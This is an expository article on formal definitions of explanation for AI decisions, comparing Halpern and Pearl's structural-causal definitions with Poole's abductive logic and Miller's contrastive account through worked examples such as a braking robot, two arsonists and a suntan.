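# Formal definitions of explanation for AI decisions: causal models and abduction

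## What a formal definition of explanation needs

A formal definition of explanation is a precise condition, written in logic or mathematics, that an answer to a "why" question must meet to count as an explanation. Formal papers call the outcome to be explained the explanandum. It might be a refused loan, a label on a scan or a robot that stopped. Philosophers of science worked on such conditions for decades before computer scientists took them up. The computer scientists had a practical motive, since people have little reason to trust a program that diagnoses faults or recommends actions if it cannot explain its findings.

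In the European Union the demand for explanations also has legal force. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used, and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might meet that duty, but handing over the algorithm does not. The ruling does not specify which of the many true statements about a credit score count as an explanation of it, and a formal definition is an attempt to do so.

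A formal definition of explanation lets a critic check a proposed explanation and a programmer write a search for explanations that satisfy it. It also lets two research groups find out whether their methods disagree or have different aims. Much of the field works without such a definition. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so these figures are rough. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

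In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) call it circular to present a method as an algorithm without stating the problem it solves, because whatever the method outputs is then correct by default. In their example, a model has to recover a quantity y from two measurements, n and m, where n is noise unrelated to y and m = y − n. The best model adds the two, because m + n = y. It is unclear, in ordinary language, whether this model "uses" n, which is unrelated to y but cancels the noise in m.

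If y = 1 and n = 3, then m = −2 and the output is 1. If the noise in the world rises to 5, m falls to −4 and the output stays at 1. But if someone types 5 into the field for n and leaves m at −2, the output rises to 3. So "the model uses n" is false if it refers to the first kind of change and true if it refers to the second, and no experiment can settle the question until someone states which they mean.

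Deep learning produced working systems well before anyone had a theory of them, so some researchers would argue that theory can wait for explanation too. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that measurable improvements in prediction gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, which explanation research lacks. That seems right, though a definition only sets a standard, and people may still find answers that meet it unhelpful.

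### One decision or the whole system

Explaining one decision is different from describing the system that made it. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) illustrates this with a model that approves or refuses loans based on age, income and debt-to-income ratio. The model refuses an applicant who has little debt but an income below its threshold. Income explains this refusal, because the model will very probably refuse anyone else with the same income, but it doesn't necessarily explain the model's decisions in general.

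Koriche and Bounia measure the difference with a probability. For a single applicant, they score a set of features by the chance that a random applicant with the same values for those features gets the same decision. For the system as a whole, they average that chance over all applicants. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income and low debt and refuses everyone else. Half of all applicants have a high income, and half have low debt, independently of income. Income alone scores 1 for anyone with a low income, since refusal is certain, and 1/2 for anyone with a high income, since the decision then depends on debt. The average score for income is therefore 3/4, while income and debt together score 1 for everyone.

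The definitions of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and that of David Poole, all concern single outcomes, so they apply to the first kind of question. An answer that fits one refusal perfectly can explain the next one poorly.

### A stopping robot as a set of equations

Halpern and Pearl build their definition on a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine the values of some from the values of others. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) traces the use of such equations back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, but the framework they use is Pearl's.

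A causal model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each of which gets its value from its own equation. A causal explanation may cite only endogenous variables. A context is one complete setting of the exogenous variables.

Finzi and Lukasiewicz (2012), in *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic*, offer an example small enough to write out in full. A mobile robot detects an obstacle. Its control system executes a stop command, the command activates two brakes, and the robot stops. Either brake would be enough. The one exogenous variable, U, is 1 if the robot has detected an obstacle and 0 if not. There are four endogenous variables, each 0 or 1: CS for the stop command, B1 and B2 for the brakes, and S for stopping. Their equations are:

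- CS = U
- B1 = CS
- B2 = CS
- S = 1 if B1 = 1 or B2 = 1; otherwise S = 0

No variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly, so the context determines a single value for every other variable. The model has two contexts, and Finzi and Lukasiewicz give the obstacle a probability of 0.7.

| Context | Probability | CS | B1 | B2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 (obstacle) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
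| U = 0 (no obstacle) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equations themselves are deterministic. All the uncertainty lies in which context is the real one, and the robot stops with probability 0.7.

The model is causal because of how it treats interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation and leaving the others in place. This assumes that each equation represents a separate mechanism, which an outside action can change without affecting the rest. If a mechanic disables brake 2, B2 = 0 replaces the equation B2 = CS, and the equation for S reduces to S = B1. In the context with an obstacle, CS and B1 are still 1, so the robot stops. If the mechanic disables both brakes, the command is still issued, but the robot keeps moving.

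Intervening on a variable differs from observing it because an intervention affects only what lies downstream. If someone observes that brake 2 is inactive in a robot nobody has touched, they can infer from B2 = 0 that CS = 0 and therefore that there is no obstacle. Given this observation, the probability that the robot stops is 0. If they instead disable brake 2, they learn nothing about obstacles, and the probability that the robot stops remains 0.7.

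This is also why the model can answer questions about what would have happened. To check whether the robot would have stopped without the stop command, we set CS to 0 in the context with an obstacle. Both brakes then stay off, and the robot does not stop. Without brake 1, the robot would still have stopped because of brake 2, and vice versa. The simplest test of causation, the "but for" test, counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, neither brake caused the robot to stop, which is hard to accept when both were working. Halpern and Pearl designed their notions of weak and actual cause to deal with cases like this.

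The approach carries over easily to software. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats a simple binary circuit as a causal model, where running the computation forward corresponds to solving the equations. An engineer who has the code doesn't need to guess the equations, but must still choose which quantities in the code to treat as variables. Any explanation can include only those variables.

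### The same robot as a logic program

Poole, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, starts from a logic program: a list of rules, each of which makes one statement true if certain others are. For the robot, with the arrow read as "if", the rules are:

- the stop command runs ← there is an obstacle
- brake 1 is active ← the stop command runs
- brake 2 is active ← the stop command runs
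- the robot stops ← brake 1 is active or brake 2 is active

The rules don't determine whether there is an obstacle. The independent choice logic, which Poole (1998) sets out in *Abducing through Negation as Failure*, represents the possibilities in a choice space, a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of possible results, exactly one of which occurs. The robot example needs only one alternative, {obstacle, no obstacle}, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

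A total choice picks one result from every alternative. Together with the rules, each total choice produces one possible world, in which every statement is either true or false. The choice "obstacle" produces a world where the command runs, both brakes are active and the robot stops, while "no obstacle" produces a world where none of this happens. Logic programs produce the second world through a convention called negation as failure, which counts a statement as false if the rules give no way to derive it. With no obstacle, the rules give no way to derive that the command runs, so "the command does not run" holds in that world.

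Poole multiplies the probabilities of the individual results to get the probability of a world. The example has only one alternative so far, so we add a second, {brake 2 works, brake 2 faulty}, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. We also change the third rule so that brake 2 is active only if the command runs and the brake works. There are now four total choices and four worlds.

| Total choice | Probability of the world | Brake 2 active | Robot stops |
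|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle, brake 2 works | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | yes | yes |
| obstacle, brake 2 faulty | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | no | yes |
| no obstacle, brake 2 works | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | no | no |
| no obstacle, brake 2 faulty | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | no | no |

The probability of a statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. For "brake 2 is active" that is 0.63. For "the robot stops" it is 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70, the same as before, because brake 1 can stop the robot when brake 2 is inactive. Multiplying the probabilities of alternatives is valid only if the alternatives are independent. Poole's format preserves this independence because no rule may have a result from the choice space as its conclusion, so the rules cannot force a choice. The rules must also be acyclic, like the robot's equations, which guarantees exactly one world for each total choice.

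The two versions of the robot match closely, with the choice space corresponding to the exogenous variable and the rules to the equations. Finzi and Lukasiewicz give a general translation in both directions. So the dispute between the two families is not over how to model the robot.

### Abduction

Poole's explanations come from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would yield it. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the term for a third form of reasoning, alongside deduction and induction. Suppose a robot follows the rule that it stops when there is an obstacle. Deduction is reasoning from the rule and the presence of an obstacle to the conclusion that the robot stops. Induction is reasoning to the rule from cases in which there was an obstacle and the robot stopped. Abduction is reasoning from the rule and the fact that the robot stopped to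 the hypothesis that there was an obstacle. Peirce thought abduction was weak because it supports only the conclusion that the explanation may be true.

Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, in *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, use an example with three rules: if it rained last night, the grass is wet; if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet; and if the grass is wet, your shoes are wet. The observation to explain is that your shoes are wet. To a first approximation, an abductive explanation is a set of assumptions that is consistent with the rules and, together with them, implies the observation. "It rained last night" and "the sprinkler was on" each qualify. The two together also qualify, but Kakas and colleagues prefer explanations with no superfluous assumptions. New information can overturn an abductive explanation. For example, learning that last night was dry rules out rain and leaves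 only the sprinkler.

"The grass is wet" also passes the two conditions, as does "your shoes are wet", which trivially implies itself. To exclude such answers, Kakas and colleagues assume that the class of permitted assumptions is fixed in advance. One of their reasons is that we want to explain an effect by a cause and not by another effect. In Poole's logic, the choice space supplies the permitted assumptions, and an explanation is a composite choice, which is a consistent selection of results from some of the alternatives.

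"Abduction" has other meanings in related work. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) follows Pearl in using it for a preliminary step, which is to work out the values of the exogenous variables from a known input and output before tracing causes through the equations. For the stopped robot, this step gives U = 1. Poole's method gives the same result, but he takes it as the explanation itself rather than preparation for one. Researchers who study classifiers also call some of an input's features an "abductive explanation" when those features are enough to fix the output.

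### Causes or assumptions

A formal definition of explanation has to specify whether an explanation cites causes among the modelled events or assumptions from which the outcome follows. The second option looks simpler because implication is well understood, while philosophers have argued about causation for centuries. The philosopher Carl Hempel took roughly this approach. He held that explaining an event means giving a sound deductive argument for it, with at least one law of nature among the premises that the argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes his account in detail.

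A sound argument from a law is not always an explanation, as the example of a flagpole shows. Suppose the pole is 6 metres high and the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, an angle whose tangent is 0.75. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 6 / 0.75 = 8 metres long. This argument explains the length of the shadow. We can also start from the shadow and calculate that the pole is 8 × 0.75 = 6 metres high. The second argument uses the same law and is just as sound, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of the pole's height, so explanation runs in only one direction here even though implication runs in both.

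The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Probability cannot replace causation either, because different causal structures can produce the same statistical dependence. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, attribute the known problems of Hempel's and Salmon's accounts to their neglect of causality. Philosophers have not settled whether explanations must be causal, and a good deal of recent work explores non-causal ones.

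A structural causal model handles the flagpole example correctly because its equations have a direction. The pole's height appears in the equation that determines the shadow's length, so sawing the pole down to 3 metres shortens the shadow to 4 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole. An abductive system can also handle the example correctly if its author lists heights among the permitted assumptions and shadows among the conclusions. If the author does the reverse, the system will explain the pole's height by the shadow's length, and this explanation will still meet the two conditions on abductive explanations.

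A modeller can also write a causal equation backwards, so that a pole's height depends on the length of its shadow. That equation falsely predicts that shortening the shadow with a lamp would shorten the pole, and a simple experiment can refute it. A backward rule of implication is true, because it states only that the height follows from the shadow's length and predicts nothing about the effect of a lamp. Causal definitions therefore exclude some bad answers that definitions based on implication allow, but they require the modeller to know what would happen under interventions.

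Halpern and Pearl also require that a good answer tell the person who asks something new, and that the person be able to see that it would, if true, be a cause of the outcome. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which someone asks why a Mr. Johansson has lung cancer. His years of work in asbestos manufacturing are an explanation for a person who knows that asbestos can cause lung cancer but did not know about the job. A person who already knew about the job needs to hear about the connection between asbestos fibres and cancer.

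The two families explain the stopping robot differently. Poole's explanations consist of results from the choice space, so the answer to "why did it stop?" is "there was an obstacle", with no mention of the brakes. A causal explanation may cite only endogenous variables, so it can mention the stop command or a brake but not the obstacle, which the model represents by the exogenous variable U. The modeller can include the obstacle by adding an endogenous variable that copies U. Whether that is worth doing depends on the audience, since a bystander wants to hear about the obstacle but a technician who suspects a worn brake does not.

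## A forest fire with two arsonists: explanation as an unknown cause

Either of the robot's two brakes could have stopped it alone, so by the but-for test neither brake was a cause. Halpern and Pearl developed their answer to this problem using the example of a forest fire. Two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and both matches set trees burning. In the "either match" version, one match is enough to burn down the whole forest. In the "both matches" version, it takes both to burn down the forest, because a single fire would die out.

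The two versions share the same variables. The exogenous variable U fixes what the arsonists intend to do, with one value for each combination of intentions. ML1 is 1 if arsonist 1 drops a lit match and 0 if not, ML2 is the same for arsonist 2, and FB is 1 if the forest burns down. Only the equation for FB differs:

- either match: FB = max(ML1, ML2)
- both matches: FB = min(ML1, ML2)

In the actual context both arsonists drop their matches, so ML1, ML2 and FB are all 1.

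The but-for test works well for the both-matches fire. If we set ML1 to 0, FB becomes min(0, 1) = 0, so the forest would have survived without arsonist 1. The same is true of arsonist 2, so both are causes. In the either-match fire, setting ML1 to 0 gives max(0, 1) = 1, and setting ML2 to 0 gives max(1, 0) = 1, so by this test neither arsonist caused the fire. This problem matters outside philosophy too, because but-for is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits, according to Halpern (2008) in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*.

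### Testing one arsonist

To fix the but-for test, Halpern and Pearl apply it after changing something else. If the second match had not been lit (ML2 = 0), the fire would have depended on the first. They call a contrary-to-fact change like this a contingency. Allowing every contingency would make far too many things count as causes, so the definition also needs a condition that limits which ones can be used.

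The journal version of their paper, from 2005, has the following definition. Let φ be the outcome to be explained, and let X = x be a set of facts, each giving the value of one endogenous variable. The notation [Y ← y] φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set Y to y. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in a context if it meets these conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the context.
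- **AC2.** There is a way to divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that:
  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. In words, changing X to x′ under the contingency W = w′ prevents the outcome.
  - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values. In words, as long as X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs when we impose all or any part of the contingency, even if we also hold some of the variables in Z at their actual values.
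- **AC3.** No proper subset of X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

X affects the outcome through the variables in Z, and W contains the remaining variables. To test whether arsonist 1 is a cause of the either-match fire, we put ML1 and FB in Z and ML2 in W, and choose the contingency ML2 = 0.

- AC1 holds because arsonist 1 dropped a match and the forest burned down.
- AC2(a) holds because with ML1 = 0 and ML2 = 0, FB = max(0, 0) = 0.
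- AC2(b) requires two checks, since we can impose the contingency or leave ML2 alone. With ML1 = 1 and ML2 = 0, FB = max(1, 0) = 1. With ML1 = 1 and ML2 = 1, FB = max(1, 1) = 1. Holding FB at its actual value of 1 changes nothing.
- AC3 holds because the only smaller set is the empty one. With no fact to change, AC2(a) would require the contingency to prevent the fire, and AC2(b) would require it not to.

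Arsonist 1's match is therefore an actual cause of the fire, and by the same argument so is arsonist 2's. When the fire needs both matches, we can keep ML2 at its actual value of 1. AC2(a) is then the ordinary but-for test, which is met because setting ML1 to 0 gives min(0, 1) = 0. AC2(b) holds automatically because ML2 has not changed.

A weak cause is a set of facts that meets AC1 and AC2, but not necessarily AC3. *Complexity Results for Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (Eiter and Lukasiewicz, 2001) points out that the two matches together are a weak cause of the either-match fire. They aren't an actual cause, because each match alone meets AC1 and AC2. "Arsonist 1 dropped a match and sneezed" is also a weak cause, and AC3 is there to remove the sneeze. Halpern and Pearl called a weak cause a "sufficient cause", but Halpern later used that name for something else.

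### Which contingencies are allowed

AC2(b) looks fussy with its two kinds of subset, but each kind excludes a different sort of false cause.

The subsets of Z matter when one potential cause takes effect before another can. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suppose the model includes a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's throw satisfies AC2(a) under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, because the bottle then shatters only if Billy throws. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that variable at its actual value while keeping Suzy from throwing, the bottle stays whole even when Billy throws, so AC2(b) fails. Suzy's throw passes, because her rock still hits the bottle when Billy does not throw.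 Without the variables for hitting, Suzy and Billy would be interchangeable, like the two arsonists, and both throws would count as causes.

Halpern and Pearl added the subsets of W in 2005. Their 2001 version required only that the outcome still occur under the whole contingency, and Mark Hopkins and Pearl then found a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. A's loading of B's gun should not count as a cause of the death, because nobody fired that gun. Yet under the contingency that B shoots and C does not, the prisoner dies only if A loaded the gun, so the 2001 version counts the loading as a cause. The 2005 version also requires the prisoner to die if we impose only half of the contingency, stopping C while B still does not shoot. The prisoner lives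 in that case because nobody shoots, so the 2005 version does not count the loading as a cause.

### Are causes always single facts?

The two arsonists are separate causes of the both-matches fire, not one joint cause. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that every actual cause under the 2001 definition is a single fact. Halpern and Pearl repeated the result for the 2005 definition, but it turned out to be false there.

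The counterexample, which Halpern published in 2008, is an election in which A and B both vote for a candidate. She wins if A votes for her, or if two optical scanners both record B's vote. A also has access to the scanners, and would set both to 0 if A did not vote for her. If C1 and C2 are the scanners' readings, then C1 = C2 = min(A, B), and the candidate wins if A = 1 or C1 = C2 = 1.

The two scanner readings together pass AC2 under the contingency A = 0, because she loses if both are 0 and wins if both are 1, whether A is 0 or 1. The first reading alone fails AC2(b). The result can depend on it only if A = 0, but if we set A to 0 and hold just the first reading at 1, the second drops to min(0, 1) = 0 and she loses. The same is true of the second reading, so the smallest cause here contains two facts.

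Halpern also proved that this cannot happen when no other endogenous variable affects the candidates for cause. The arsonist example meets that condition because each match depends only on U. He found that all the standard examples in the philosophical and legal literature also have single-fact causes.

### From causes to explanations

A test for causes assumes that we know everything that happened. Someone who asks for an explanation doesn't, and Halpern and Pearl represent what the asker does not know by a set K of contexts, those that the asker considers possible. The basic version of their definition assumes that the asker knows the equations. Relative to K, a set of facts X = x is an explanation of φ if:

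- **EX1.** φ holds in every context in K, so the asker already accepts that the outcome occurred.
- **EX2.** X = x is a weak cause of φ in every context in K where X = x is true.
- **EX3.** No proper subset of X = x meets EX2.
- **EX4.** X = x is true in some context in K and false in some other, so the asker does not know whether it is true.

Suppose a fire investigator knows that the forest burned down and that only these two people could have set the fire. In the either-match fire, K has three contexts: arsonist 1 alone, arsonist 2 alone, or both. Arsonist 1's match is a weak cause in both contexts where it was lit, and it was not lit in the third, so it is an explanation. Arsonist 2's match is too. The two together fail EX3, because one is enough.

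In the fire that needs both matches, the same investigator knows that both were lit, because the forest could not have burned down otherwise. This leaves her only one possible context, so EX4 rules out every explanation, even though both matches are causes.

Suppose lightning alone can also burn down the forest in the scenario where the arsonists need both matches. The forest now burns down in five contexts.

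| Match 1 | Match 2 | Lightning | Is match 1 a weak cause? | Are both matches together a weak cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lit | lit | no | yes | yes |
| lit | lit | yes | yes | yes |
| lit | not lit | yes | no | not true here |
| not lit | lit | yes | not true here | not true here |
| not lit | not lit | yes | not true here | not true here |

Match 1 alone is not an explanation because it did not cause the fire in the context where arsonist 1 acted alone and lightning burned down the forest. This context has the same structure as the prisoner's death. Arsonist 1's match corresponds to loading the gun, arsonist 2's inaction to not firing it, and the lightning to C. Under the looser 2001 condition, match 1 would have counted as a cause in this context, and naming one arsonist would have been enough to explain the fire.

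The two matches together are an explanation. They are a weak cause in the two contexts where both were lit, neither match meets EX2 without the other, and the investigator cannot be sure that both were lit. Lightning is also an explanation, because it is a weak cause in every context where it struck and there is one context where it didn't strike. If either match alone could start the fire, and lightning could too, then match 1, match 2 and lightning would each be an explanation, because each would be a weak cause in every context where it occurred.

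Halpern and Pearl also argue informally that naming one arsonist is not enough, because an investigator who hears only about arsonist 1 will go on to look for the accomplice. The formal definition matches this reasoning only for some sets K. If she knows that these two always work together, K contains no contexts with only one lit match, so match 1 is a weak cause wherever it was lit. Naming arsonist 1 then explains the fire, and naming both fails EX3. This seems right, since she can infer the accomplice from the one name. If she instead thinks it possible but very improbable that arsonist 1 acted alone and lightning struck, naming arsonist 1 is still a good partial explanation, which fails only in improbable contexts.

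EX1 to EX4 do not require an explanation to be true. If arsonist 2 acted alone in the either-match fire, "arsonist 1 dropped a match" still meets all four conditions, as long as the investigator considers it possible. Halpern and Pearl note that we can easily add the actual context to the definition and require the explanation to hold in it. Anyone who has to act on the explanation needs this requirement.

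### "One or the other of them did it"

An explanation in this definition is always a list of facts joined by "and". People often explain things with "or", as when an investigator says that one of the two arsonists must have done it but she can't tell which. Halpern and Pearl accept that such answers make sense, but excluded them because they could not find a good way to fit them into the definition.

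If an unattended campfire is a third possible cause of the both-matches fire, then "There were two arsonists, or there was lightning, or there was an unattended campfire" is true in every context in K, so EX4 excludes it. If we drop any one of the three options, the statement passes EX4 because it is no longer certain. If the model also included explosions and spontaneous combustion, a statement listing all but one of the possible causes would pass, while the complete list would fail. Halpern and Pearl call this distinction artificial. They also found no reasonable way to restate EX3, which compares a set of facts with its subsets, for statements joined by "or".

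This difficulty doesn't arise for causes, because once we know all the facts, "A or B caused the fire" can only mean that A caused it or that B did.

We can get round the ban by changing the model. For the either-match fire, we replace ML1 and ML2 with a single variable ML, which is 1 if at least one arsonist drops a match. If lightning is the only rival cause, K has three contexts: arson alone, lightning alone, and both. ML = 1 is a weak cause in the two contexts with arson and false in the one without, so "there was an arsonist" is an explanation. The rival cause is essential because without it the investigator would already know that there was an arsonist.

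This works, but it leaves the decision to the modeller instead of the definition, and the modeller has to foresee which groupings people will want. A model with all three variables can give both kinds of answer, whereas one with ML alone cannot identify the arsonist.

### April rain and a June fire

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett devised a harder case. It rains heavily in April, there are electrical storms in May and June, and in June lightning sets the forest on fire. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and there would have been no fire in June, so the rain caused the June fire according to the but-for test. Bennett found that unacceptable because delaying a fire by a month does not cause it.

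Halpern and Pearl answer that the rain caused the fire to be in June but did not cause there to be a fire. Their model has a variable for April rain, one for the storms and one for the fire, with the values "none", "May" and "June". They leave out the equations as obvious, but their verdicts fix most of the entries:

| Storms | No April rain | Heavy April rain |
|---|---|---|
| none | no fire | no fire |
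| May only | fire in May | fire in May or June |
| June only | fire in June | fire in June |
| May and June | fire in May | fire in June |

The rain passes the but-for test for the outcome "fire in June" in the bottom row, because removing it moves the fire to May. It makes no difference in any row to the outcome "fire in May or June", and no contingency can satisfy AC2(a) without violating AC2(b), so the rain is not a cause of that outcome. The storms are a cause of both outcomes.

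Explanations work the same way. Suppose the asker knows that there was a fire and at least one storm, but not when the storms were or whether it rained. Each of the three possible storm patterns explains the fire, but neither rain nor its absence does. To explain why the fire was in June, Halpern and Pearl consider three contexts: rain with a June storm, rain with storms in both months, and no rain with a June storm. In this case, the rain is an explanation, and so is each of the two storm patterns.

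These verdicts depend on one doubtful entry in the table. Halpern and Pearl assume that the forest burns after heavy April rain and a storm in May only, but in the story, rain seems to protect it from a May storm. If we change that entry to "no fire", the rain is still not a cause of there being a fire. A dry April, however, becomes one, because under the contingency of a storm in May only, the forest burns if April was dry and survives if it was wet. "It did not rain in April" then meets EX1 to EX4 and explains the fire, contrary to what Halpern and Pearl report. I would not count this against the definition, since a dry spring is a good explanation of a forest fire. But it shows that the verdict can depend on an equation that the modeller thought too obvious to write down.

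The June result is stranger because, to explain the June fire, the rain must be a weak cause of it even in the context where the only storm was in June. In that context, the forest would have burned in June with or without the rain. The rain counts as a weak cause only under the contingency of an additional storm in May, which did not happen.

Halpern discussed a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and left it unpoisoned. Most people would not say that the antidote caused the victim to survive. The 2005 definition counts it as a cause because survival depends on the antidote under the contingency that the assassin poisons the coffee. The equations are the same as for a fire that either match can start, with "no poison" and "antidote" in place of the two matches. A definition that uses only the equations must treat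 the two cases alike, so no adjustment to AC2 can count the arsonist's match as a cause without also counting the antidote.

His solution was to rank possible worlds by how normal they are and to let AC2(a) use only worlds at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so the bodyguard no longer counts as a cause. Nor would the April rain, if a dry April followed by storms in both months is less normal than what happened. The drawback is that the modeller must now supply judgements of normality as well as the equations.

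### Facts the asker already knows

If the asker knows about the April rain and both storms, K contains only one context. EX4 then has the odd consequence that there is no explanation of the June fire, or of there being a fire at all. Halpern and Pearl comment that she already knows why the forest burned.

Halpern and Pearl judge whether a fact is an explanation relative to what a person knew before discovering it. This answers the apparent objection that people say "Aha! That explains it" about a fact they have just learned and therefore know. Halpern and Pearl also accept that some events have no explanation, since people do call some events inexplicable.

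The reply deals with the "Aha!" case, but two different situations still have the same formal result, which is that there is no explanation. In one, the asker already knows all the facts and needs no explanation. In the other, nothing in the model would account for the outcome in every context the asker considers possible. People would call the event inexplicable only in the second situation.

An asker may also know the facts but not how they are connected. Halpern and Pearl's general definition covers this case. In it, K contains pairs of a model and a context, and an explanation has two parts: a statement about how the world works and a set of facts. Their example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people who have had syphilis for a long time, and only in a few of them. A doctor who knows this can infer syphilis from paresis and needs no explanation. Someone who knows neither the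 connection nor the patient's history needs an explanation that gives both.

In the general definition, however, EX4 still requires the set of facts to be unknown. An asker may already know about Mr. Johansson's job in asbestos manufacturing. If the model includes only the job and the illness, the job is true in every situation the asker considers possible, so it fails EX4. The asker then gets no explanation, although Halpern and Pearl meant them to get one about the asbestos fibres.

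### Why this rather than that

Bennett's puzzle becomes easier if we ask a more exact question. The rain is a good answer to why there was a fire in June rather than in May, but a poor answer to why there was a fire in June rather than no fire.

Halpern and Pearl sketched how to build this into the test for causes. AC2(a) normally requires that the outcome not occur. To test whether the April rain caused the fire to occur in June rather than May, we require instead that a fire occur in May. The rain passes this test, since a dry April with storms in both months leads to a fire in May. To test whether the rain caused a fire in June rather than no fire, we require that there be no fire. With a dry April, that happens only if there are no storms, but then there is no fire after a wet April either, so the rain fails AC2(b).

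Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) developed the idea into a full account. Miller had concluded from a survey of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that people who ask "why P?" nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unsaid. P is the fact and Q is the foil, which is often what the person expected. He follows the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that a good answer cites a difference: something that caused P and that has no counterpart among the events leading up to Q not happening.

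Miller's example is a program that classifies images of arthropods by five features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels an image "bee". All five features are causes of the label, because changing any one of them would change the output. A user who expected "fly" does not want all five. Miller therefore defines a contrastive cause as a pair of settings of the same variables. The actual setting must be part of a cause of the fact. The alternative setting must be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. No variable may have the same value in both settings, and the pair must be as large as these conditions permit. The explanation for "bee rather than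 fly" is that the image shows a stinger instead of none, and four wings instead of two. It excludes the six legs, five eyes and compound eyes because a fly has them too.

Some philosophers have argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", and so would need no new definition. Miller, following Lipton, replies that answering the two questions takes different amounts of knowledge. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings cannot give all the causes of the label "bee", but can explain why it isn't "fly".

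Miller uses Halpern's 2015 test for causes, which is simpler than the 2005 test, though Miller's definitions would work with either. He also proved that his contrastive explanations can be defined equivalently in terms of Halpern and Pearl's ordinary explanations. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) treats this equivalence as both a strength and a weakness, because the equivalent version is simpler but depends on the ordinary definition. If the ordinary definition admits a bad explanation, the contrastive one can admit it too.

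The foil in these questions is something that did not happen. Miller distinguishes them from questions that compare two real cases, such as why the program labelled this image "bee" but last week's image "fly". The answer to a question of this second kind pairs part of a cause of one label with part of a cause of the other, and needs no hypothetical situation. When he revised the paper, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on such questions, although users do ask them. In one study he cites, some clinicians using AI-supported diagnosis in intensive care wanted to see past patients who had similar symptoms but had received a different diagnosis.

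## A suntan and a dead television: explanations that hold only in part

Under EX1 to EX4, an explanation has to be a weak cause in every context where it is true, and many everyday answers don't quite meet this condition. Halpern and Pearl illustrated the problem with an example from Gärdenfors. Someone asks why Victoria is tanned and hears that she went on holiday to the Canary Islands. Most people would accept that answer, even though it may have been cloudy there, in which case she got her tan somewhere else.

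In the model, Victoria is tanned if she went to the islands and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. Halpern and Pearl did not give prior probabilities for these three facts. Suppose the asker, before seeing her, put the chance of the trip at 1/2, of sun on the islands at 3/5 and of a salon visit at 1/6, and treated the three as independent. She is then tanned in 25 of 60 equally likely cases.

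| Went to the islands | Sunny there | Went to a salon | Cases | Is the trip a weak cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 15 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | not true here |
| no | no | yes | 2 | not true here |

When the islands were cloudy, her tan would depend on the trip only if we changed two things, making the islands sunny and having her skip the salon. AC2(b) requires her to be tanned even if we make only one of these changes. If she skips the salon and the islands stay cloudy, she stays pale, so the trip is not a weak cause in that context. That one context is enough to rule out the trip as an explanation.

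"She went to the islands and it was sunny" is a full explanation of the suntan. Halpern and Pearl called it the only full explanation, but the salon visit also meets their definition, because the visit is a weak cause of the suntan in all four contexts where it happened.

### How good is a partial explanation?

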